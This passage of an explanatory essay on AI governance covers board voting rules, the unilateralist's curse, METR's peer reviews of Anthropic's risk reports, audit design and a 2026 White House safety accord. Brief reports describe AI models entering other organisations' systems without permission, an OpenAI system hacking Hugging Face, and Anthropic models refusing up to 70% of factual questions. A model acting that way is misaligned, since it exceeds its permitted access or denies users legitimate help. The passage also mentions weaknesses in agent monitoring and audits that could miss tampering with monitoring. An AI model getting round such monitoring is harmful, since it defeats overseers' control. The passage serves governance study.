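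A better voting rule cannot remove the problem entirely. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always give a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts any consistent opinions from its members and treats all members alike and all propositions alike. In the table, "The model is dangerous", "the safeguards are inadequate" and "these are not both true" each have two supporters, so an even-handed procedure must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting them all is a contradiction, and so is rejecting them all, because rejecting the third means accepting that the first two are both true.

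A board therefore has to give something up. It can let one person settle contradictions, which gives that person power over the others. It can require a large majority on every question, which leaves some questions undecided. Or it can vote only on the reasons and let the decision follow from them, in which case the company in the example would hold the release.

Voting on reasons makes it easier for outsiders to challenge a decision, because they can see which claims the board accepted. It makes the decision more accurate only in some circumstances. In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz used Condorcet's theorem to compare voting on reasons with voting directly on the decision. They found that voting on reasons is always more likely to produce the right decision for the right reasons. But a small group of less competent voters may reach the right decision more often by voting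 on it directly, because errors about the reasons sometimes cancel out.

Their formulas can be applied to a board of five directors who are each right 60% of the time about each reason. Suppose that each reason is true half the time, independently of the other. Voting on the decision is then right 76% of the time overall, and voting on the reasons 73%. But when the model is dangerous and the safeguards are inadequate, the board holds the release 47% of the time if it votes on the reasons, and only 25% of the time if it votes on the decision. Voting on the reasons also leads the board to hold back 18% of the models it should release, compared with 7% when it votes on the decision. If a wrongful release would do much more harm than a wrongful delay, voting on the reasons is better despite its lower overall accuracy.

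The main drawback of voting on reasons is that whoever chooses the reasons gains influence over the result. A chief executive who wants to release a model could add a third condition for holding it back, such as "a delay would make the model safer", and would then need to win only one of three votes. The procedure can also bind directors to a decision that most of them oppose.

### When any one developer can go ahead

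When five developers decide separately, any one of them can release a model without the approval of a majority. Suppose each has built a similar model that would be unsafe to release, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that at least one developer releases its model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten developers, it would be about 65%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They compare it to an auction in which the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. In AI development, the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have released them, and in 1859 a wealthy grazier did, expecting that they "could do little harm". Rabbits later destroyed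 large areas of farmland.

The curse affects even developers who care only about the common good, so ending the race between them would not remove it. Commercial pressure makes it worse by biasing their judgements towards release. Shared evidence makes it milder, although it weakens a board. If all five developers relied on the same test, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance of an unsafe release would fall towards 10%.

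The model assumes that an action has the same value whoever takes it. This assumption fits the publication of a dangerous technique better than the release of five different products. The curse is most harmful when nobody can undo the action. A company can withdraw an AI model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall model weights that others have downloaded.

Developers could reduce the risk without talking to one another if each demanded stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, a developer with three peers should go ahead only if its estimate of the benefit is above zero by about the size of a typical error. But a developer this careful may lose customers to a less careful one. A binding majority vote would reduce the risk more. With the same 10% error rate, a majority of five developers would approve an unsafe release less than 1% of the time.

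A vote helps only if the losers comply, and Bostrom and colleagues ask whether someone who intends to ignore the result should have a vote. They also note that a vote among those able to carry out a project may be biased, because people who thought it was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to do it. This is a serious problem for a vote among AI developers, whose founders mostly thought that building advanced AI was worthwhile. Such a vote would also exclude almost everyone who would bear the risk.

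The main objection to discouraging unilateral action is that a lot of progress has come from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes this objection further. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. In AI, a rule can avoid much of this conflict by restricting releases but not warnings. An employee who reveals a danger is also acting alone, but usually helps others decide for themselves.

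### How many votes a release should need

Giving everyone a veto is the most direct way to stop one reckless optimist, but it lets one excessive pessimist block a good decision. Bostrom and colleagues describe such blocking as the same curse in reverse. The table shows the trade-off for five people who each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a model, whether the model is safe or unsafe.

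| Votes needed for release | Chance of releasing an unsafe model | Chance of blocking a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four | 0.05% | 8% |
| Five (everyone has a veto) | 0.001% | 41% |

The best threshold depends on how much worse one error is than the other. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Condorcet jury theorem* recommends giving one side an advantage when the two kinds of error differ. If safe and unsafe models are equally common, a model is nine times as likely to be safe as unsafe after a vote of three to two for release, and 729 times as likely after a vote of four to one. Three votes are enough if a wrongful release is up to nine times as bad as a wrongful delay, and four are enough if it is up to 729 times as bad. Beyond that, the group should require unanimity. A simple majority is enough for a chatbot that gives poor tax advice. For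 a model that might help to cause an irreversible catastrophe, the ratio could well be in the thousands, which would require unanimity.

These figures overstate the protection a veto gives when everyone relies on the same tests, because a single misleading result can convince all five people. Members under a unanimity rule may also keep talking until the last dissenter gives in. Grofman and colleagues report models of juries in which majority verdicts produce fewer errors of both kinds than unanimous ones. A key assumption of these models is that a correct minority is no more persuasive than a mistaken one.

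Vetoes favour the status quo, so their effect depends on what happens by default when members disagree. A unanimity rule lets one doubtful director stop a release, but if the rule also applies to pauses, one optimistic director can keep the training going. Members can also use a veto for their own ends, as the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have sometimes done, and a developer with a veto over a rival's release would have a commercial reason to use it. A time limit would reduce the harm a veto can do. For example, a single director could stop a release for 30 days after giving written reasons, but would need the support of others for a longer delay.

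## Peer review of safety claims

Directors who all rely on one briefing will share its mistakes, so a board benefits from people who check the evidence behind it for errors. In peer review, people of comparable expertise criticise someone's evidence and reasoning, without a fixed pass mark. An auditor compares facts and conduct with a stated standard, whereas a peer reviewer can also object that the standard is wrong or that the argument leaves out the main danger. This suits AI safety claims at the moment because nobody has settled what a developer must show to prove a new model safe.

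Peer reviewers need to be independent to catch errors, since people who helped build an argument tend to overlook the same gaps when they review it. They also need access to the evidence, because a summary can be consistent and still wrong. The author then has to answer each objection, either by correcting the work or by explaining why the objection fails. At a scientific journal, the editor enforces this by refusing to publish the work otherwise. AI developers publish their own safety reports, so no editor can make them respond to reviewers.

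### How much scientific reviewers catch

Some of the best evidence on whether reviewers agree comes from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2014, its organisers sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two committees that worked separately. The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
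| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 57% | 51% |

The last row follows from the one above it. If each committee accepts a share *a* of the papers and they disagree about a share *d*, each rejects *d*/(2*a*) of what the other accepts. In 2014, *a* was about 22.5%. Committees choosing at random would have rejected 1 − *a*, or about 78%, of each other's choices, so the actual committees did only modestly better than chance. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later found that reviewers' scores for the accepted papers did not predict how often other researchers cited those papers. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

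These figures probably understate how well reviewers would judge safety claims. A conference has a limited number of places, and its reviewers also judge whether a paper is new and interesting, which is partly a matter of taste. The number of errors reviewers find is more relevant. In a 2008 study, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent papers with nine planted major errors each to reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the errors in the first paper.

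If a reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing any given error, three reviewers working independently have a 66% chance that at least one of them will notice it, and ten have a 97% chance. One group's approval is therefore weak evidence that a safety argument is sound. A specific objection is more useful because anyone with access to the evidence can check it.

### Why nuclear operators listened to one another

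After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff on loan from other operators, visit each plant roughly every two years for about two weeks. They watch the control room, question managers, and then grade the plant. INPO cannot fine a company or close a reactor.

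In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained why companies took INPO seriously anyway. Executives believed that one more serious accident could turn the public against every plant in the country. They also had a financial stake in one another's safety, because federal law requires all reactor owners to contribute to compensation after a large accident at any reactor. INPO's president presented the grades at a yearly meeting of chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant was embarrassed in front of peers. The industry's mutual insurer required membership and took the grades into account when it set premiums.

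The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, mattered too. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The commission shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's top two executives soon left.

American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, which suggests that operators had become much better at running them. INPO deserves only part of the credit, since the regulator also became stricter and changes in the electricity market rewarded reliable plants. INPO's teams and federal inspectors also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through some 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving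 a lining about a centimetre thick.

An accident at one AI developer could likewise harm the others, but AI developers have no mutual insurer that charges careless members more, and their regulators are much weaker. AI developers also compete directly, and their methods are among their most valuable secrets. Most electricity companies in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing each other how they worked.

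### Two rivals test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a limited form of mutual review in 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published its findings in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse, such as planning attacks. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more often but made more things up.

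Both companies published unflattering results about themselves and their rival, which makes the exercise more credible. However, all the models were already on sale, so the findings could not affect the decision to release them. Neither company examined the other's internal evidence or its reasons for thinking a model safe. Commercial disputes can also threaten a rival's permission to review. At about the same time, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's ordinary access to its models over an alleged breach of its terms, though it promised to keep allowing safety tests.

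### METR reads Anthropic's arguments

The non-profit METR has gone further by reviewing Anthropic's reasoning as well as its models. In 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would carry out sabotage. It showed METR all the text it had cut from the public version and asked whether the cuts were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025).

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR accepted this conclusion because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and crude to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility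 that AI would greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. Anthropic planned to revise the report in response, and METR published reviews of both versions, so readers can see what the criticism changed.

The main dispute over Anthropic's next review was about the speed of research. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differed. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two"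 would have been more informative.

The public statement was technically consistent with the estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But Anthropic had turned an uncertain estimate into a firm denial on the point that mattered most, because a doubling of the pace of progress is central to its threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nobody could have made this criticism from the public report alone. The criticism appeared on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date the report covered, and by then Anthropic had released a newer model.

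### An assessment that readers cannot check

On the same day, METR published a broader study of how fast Anthropic was progressing. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the study and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also supplied scores for unreleased models, though METR did not ask to try those models itself.

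Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. A combined score from many benchmarks gave a factor of 1.9 in the main analysis and between 1.1 and 2.9 under other assumptions. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

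The benchmark analysis does not settle the matter, and readers cannot see much of the other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish, which may be true but which outsiders cannot verify.

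Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious concern, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could intensify the race. But a company could also use the same reason to hide something embarrassing, and Anthropic alone decided what to remove. Partway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

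Five days after METR's publications, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. METR's assessment may have hastened the announcement, but *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Both the warning and the announcement appeared in securities filings. A company can face legal liability for misleading investors, which is probably a stronger incentive to be frank than a reviewer's disapproval.

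### When Anthropic has to accept a review

Anthropic chose to give METR this access, but its Responsible Scaling Policy can also require it to obtain an external review. Version 3.4 requires one if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model (one that Anthropic judges to have crossed the threshold for automated research) and the public version is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if the cuts prevent readers from meaningfully judging whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted.

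Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to require a review of any risk report. It had not used this power when the August report came out, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting its board, and the trust must approve them. Reviewers must have experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and know how such tests can mislead. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not be relatives, partners or housemates of its staff. METR would probably qualify. It took no payment for the November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review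 that person's work. The policy's list of minimum requirements does not mention job offers, although they are probably a common conflict in such a small field.

The reviewers receive the private report within a week of the board and the trust, redacted only as needed to obey the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the redactions. That is more freedom than METR had in October, when it reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed that review, though it did not remove anything. But the clause entitles reviewers only to the report, though Anthropic is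 expected to answer some questions. It does not give them the internal data that METR used in the autumn, so they might never learn of evidence that the report omitted.

Anthropic's November announcement does not appear to have triggered the clause yet. The clause takes effect only when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and the announcement rested partly on models Anthropic expects to build. In the safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the announcement, Anthropic wrote that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, so the next is due by about February 2027.

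That report will be the first real test. Anthropic could argue that none of the models it covers has crossed the threshold and that only a later one will. This would fit the clause's wording but be awkward, because the threshold includes a doubling that the company only expects, and Anthropic intends the same threshold to define highly capable models. Whether a review is compulsory depends on the company's judgement on this point. In August, its conclusion that research had "not yet" doubled in speed also kept METR's review voluntary.

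### Too few reviewers and no power to stop a release

Few people outside the companies can judge these arguments, and the companies try to hire those who can. The largest pool of experts is rivals' employees. INPO relied on such reviewers, but AI developers that did the same would have to show competitors their most valuable secrets. AI systems could do some of the work, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August already includes a review by Claude. A model might well have caught the miscounted survey answer, but it cannot give an independent opinion on whether it can be trusted.

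Reviewers also depend on the companies for access. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It criticised them anyway, but readers cannot tell what a reviewer has chosen to leave out. METR also warned after its 2025 review that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them.

Reviewing several companies together reduces this dependence, because a company that refuses to take part stands out. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a pilot review of the risks from AI agents they use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. Heavy redaction is therefore not inevitable, although the November assessment dealt with more sensitive commercial information. A legal right of access would help more, since a company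 could not withdraw it after a bad review.

Developers worry that reviewers will leak their secrets. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels, and only the researchers directly involved may know about unreleased models, which they discuss under code names. Such precautions make it safer to show reviewers the evidence, but they don't help the public check the result. INPO accepted that limitation and kept its plant reviews private so that employees would speak frankly. For AI, a second team not chosen by the developer could examine the redacted evidence and publish whether it reached the same conclusion. A subpoena could also put the evidence before elected representatives, and the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress issue one to Anthropic.

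The most serious objection is that reviewers cannot stop a company from developing or releasing a model. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report, and any resulting plans to develop or release models, before sharing it with the board and the trust. They need explicit approval from those bodies only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already pose. Outside reviewers receive the report after the executives have decided. Even when a company accepts a criticism, the reviewer may not be able to confirm that it has fixed the problem. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, found weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its working systems, but that METR had not verified this.

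INPO had no power to stop a plant either, and Peach Bottom ignored its advice until the regulator acted. AI developers could likewise be pushed to act on reviews if insurers used the reviews to set premiums, or if a regulator required a written answer to each serious objection before a release. Without waiting for insurers or a regulator, Anthropic could make its own reviews more useful by having them finished before the board and the trust consider a report. It says it will try to do this and may later make it a requirement.

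## Audits

Audits check facts and conduct against a stated standard, so they give regulators, insurers and customers something more definite to act on than peer review does. A peer reviewer can show that a company's safety argument is weak, but a regulator can hardly fine the company for that.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, distinguishes audits from evaluations and verification, though people in the AI industry often call any outside test of a model an audit. An evaluation measures something, such as how often a model agrees to help plan an attack. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true. The audits the paper proposes combine the two, cover the company as well as its models, and use non-public information. An inspection is a visit to a site to see what is there, usually by an official with the legal power to enter, and often without notice.

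Suppose a developer announces that it tested a new model for hacking ability and found little risk. An evaluator would run hacking tests on the model. An auditor would check the company's records for whether staff tested the version customers now use, whether they left out bad results, and whether the right person approved the release. An inspector might visit the data centre to find out whether the company was also running an undeclared model.

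A test of a finished model cannot reveal that somebody skipped a procedure. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a New York Times report based on OpenAI's internal emails. According to the report, staff raised concerns about cybersecurity months before an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without the proper security checks. An auditor with access to those emails could have found the problem before the hack.

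### When an audit deters cheating

A company that cares only about its own payoff will keep to a standard if the penalty it expects for cheating is larger than the gain:

*d* × *t* × *F* > *G*

Here *d* is the chance that the auditor detects a violation, *t* is the chance that it truthfully reports a violation it has detected, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a developer gained 2 by racing while its rival was cautious. If the auditor has a 50% chance of detecting this but reports only one in five of the violations it detects, the developer has a 10% chance of being penalized, so the penalty must be more than 20 to deter racing. If the auditor reports four in five, the chance rises to 40% and a penalty of just over 5 is enough.

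Making auditors more honest can therefore replace a very large increase in fines. This is useful because legislators often struggle to pass large fines and courts may be reluctant to impose them. Auditors must also avoid falsely accusing cautious developers. If they wrongly report one in ten, being cautious also carries an expected penalty, and the fine needed in the second case rises from 5 to about 6.7.

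The penalty can include fines, lost customers, higher insurance premiums and a lower share price, but a company cannot lose more than it has. If cheating would bring in half of the company's value and the chance of punishment is 40%, the penalty would have to be 1.25 times the company's value to deter cheating. Since no fine can deter such a developer, a rule would have to prevent the violation, for example by forbidding a release until the auditor has approved it.

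The condition also assumes that the company knows it is cheating. Many safety failures are honest mistakes, which penalties cannot deter directly. An auditor may still find them, and the threat of a penalty may make staff check their work.

### How Gujarat got more honest auditors

Some of the best evidence on whether auditors can become more truthful comes from polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit, with readings from three visits. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for inaccurate reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. However, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the regulator rarely checked the results. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200, less than the cost of taking the readings,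 so some auditors had presumably not taken them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. Their trial covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use private auditors. Half of the plants, chosen at random, stayed in the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

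- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical team repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeated ones.

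Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because very low ones might have attracted attention. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so the change in incentives made the same people more honest.

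Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved those for large violations. The trial made those penalties more likely, but no harsher, by increasing *t*, and probably *d* as well, since some auditors may have started taking readings that they had previously made up.

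The trial tested all four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Factory pollution is easier to audit than AI because the law sets a numerical limit and a second team can repeat a measurement cheaply. A second team could also repeat a sample of an AI auditor's tests, but there is no agreed limit to compare the results with.

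### Road builders and mayors

Whether people follow rules depends on the chance of detection as well as on their honesty. In a 2007 study, the economist Benjamin Olken examined more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. The usual chance of a government audit was about 4%, but Olken arranged for officials to tell some villages beforehand that an audit was certain. Engineers later dug into the finished roads to estimate what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared this with the villages' accounts. The certainty of an audit reduced the share of spending that went missing from roughly 28% to about 20%. Inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on average.

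Even when an audit was certain, about a fifth of the money disappeared. The auditors mostly found procedural faults, which would seldom have supported a prosecution, so the expected penalty remained low. Officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which the auditors were less likely to treat as a violation. A developer under audit might similarly shift its risk-taking to areas the auditor does not examine.

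Audits can also work through publicity. In 2003, Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing how they spent federal money. The economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared municipalities whose results came out before the 2004 elections with equally corrupt ones whose results came out afterwards. When auditors found two violations involving corruption, publishing the report before the election reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by about seven percentage points. The effect was larger where a local radio station could spread the news.

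In a later study with Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan found that an earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made legal action against the municipality's officials 20% more likely. They attributed most of the reduction to fear of legal and other non-electoral penalties. The public cannot vote out the head of an AI company, so publicity would have to work through customers, investors and staff. The Brazilian evidence suggests that publicity works better when prosecutors also follow up on the audits.

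### What Enron's auditor gave up

The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. Early in 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client. They noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and kept the company as a client. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's own accounting experts, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen removed him from Enron matters.

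So Andersen had people who could recognise the problem, but its incentives discouraged them from acting on it. In the deterrence condition, *d* was reasonably high and *t* was low. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline auditors.

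Brundage and colleagues draw the lesson that an auditor should not depend too heavily on any one client. In other professions, a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees is a cause for concern. But Enron provided well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, though it was far more important to Andersen's Houston office and the partners who handled the account. A limit on the firm's dependence would not have addressed this, and an AI auditor would likewise need rules about what individual staff stand to gain.

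### Four levels of assurance for AI

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit for frontier developers, so that readers can tell how much confidence a result deserves. Auditors take much of what the company says on trust at the lower levels, but at the highest they assume it may be trying to deceive them.

| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
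| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system, plus some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months; test logs, decision records and staff interviews | Selective reporting and skipped procedures | Problems in areas that the auditor did not sample | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to every model and decision | Large secret training runs and most corner-cutting | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
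| 4. Very high | Continuous; several teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Small secret training runs and deliberate deception | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend first-level audits for all frontier developers and, before long, second-level audits for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought the third and fourth levels were not yet feasible but might become so in 2027 with enough investment. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at the lowest level. The costs are very uncertain but small for this industry. Six second-level audits would cost about $6 million at the low end of the estimate.

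The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate audit of one model can still give a misleading picture of the company. A developer's best-known product might be safe while its staff use a more powerful model with fewer safeguards. The product might also change after the audit, when an engineer connects it to a new tool or relaxes a filter. Safe parts can combine into an unsafe system. A company might also protect its product well but leave the model weights easy to steal, and a thief could then run the model without the safeguards the auditor approved.

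Auditors need access to unreleased models, records of how the company uses its computing power, and the people who made the decisions. To protect trade secrets, they might work at the company's offices or on monitored computers. The company should not watch the auditors' tests or train its models on them. If it refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may already do.

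Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no shares in the companies they audit, and want a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a company it audits. This is difficult because there are few experts, and many of them own shares in AI companies. The proposal would let these shareholders help with specific technical questions if they disclose their holdings.

Payment is harder to settle. A fee that doesn't depend on the result still leaves auditors hoping the client will rehire them. Brundage and colleagues discuss payment by insurers, a fund run by regulators, or a levy on the industry, but recommend only more research, with progress by the end of 2026. They think insurers may have good incentives because misjudging a risk loses them money. This incentive is weaker for the worst risks, because the policy limit caps an insurer's losses, while the public's could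 be far larger. A levy with assigned auditors would come closest to the Gujarat trial, which is the best evidence available.

Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems or insure against their failures, so they could benefit if developers bought more audits. This is a reason to check their estimates of what audits achieve, although they are open about how little the cheaper audits can detect.

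### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Elon Musk signed for xAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman for OpenAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Three of these companies had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission.

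Each company made four commitments:

- It will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they do not hack other systems.
- An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the board will oversee the work and receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

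The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date too, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

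The biggest gap in the audits is that the company sets the standard it is judged by. The auditor judges whether the controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), so a developer with weak controls could pass if those controls worked exactly as planned. The deadlines make this more likely, because a company may hire its auditor a month before its own minimum standards exist.

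Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. The same firm could therefore help design a company's controls and then approve them, much as Andersen both advised and audited Enron. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these points out. The six companies can also choose and pay their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did.

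The accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. In the deterrence condition, *F* is therefore mostly damage to a company's reputation, which happens only if outsiders learn what the auditor found. The promise has a little more weight because a company that lied about its audit to investors or customers might break existing laws against fraud or deception.

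Still, the accord goes further than the voluntary commitments of 2023, which included no outside audit of whether companies kept them. It requires companies to assign someone to check compliance, and it allows for the measures to become law later. It doesn't cover companies that did not sign, including Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer.

### What three laws can punish

Developers also face laws that carry penalties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are similar because New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had the bill rewritten to follow California's law more closely. The European Union's AI Act gives the authorities considerably more power. The table lists the duties of the largest developers.

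| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new frontier models | Much the same as SB 53 | Test the most powerful models, reduce their systemic risks and keep them secure |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
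| Outside checks | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit | Independent evaluation under a voluntary code; the European Commission can test models itself |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

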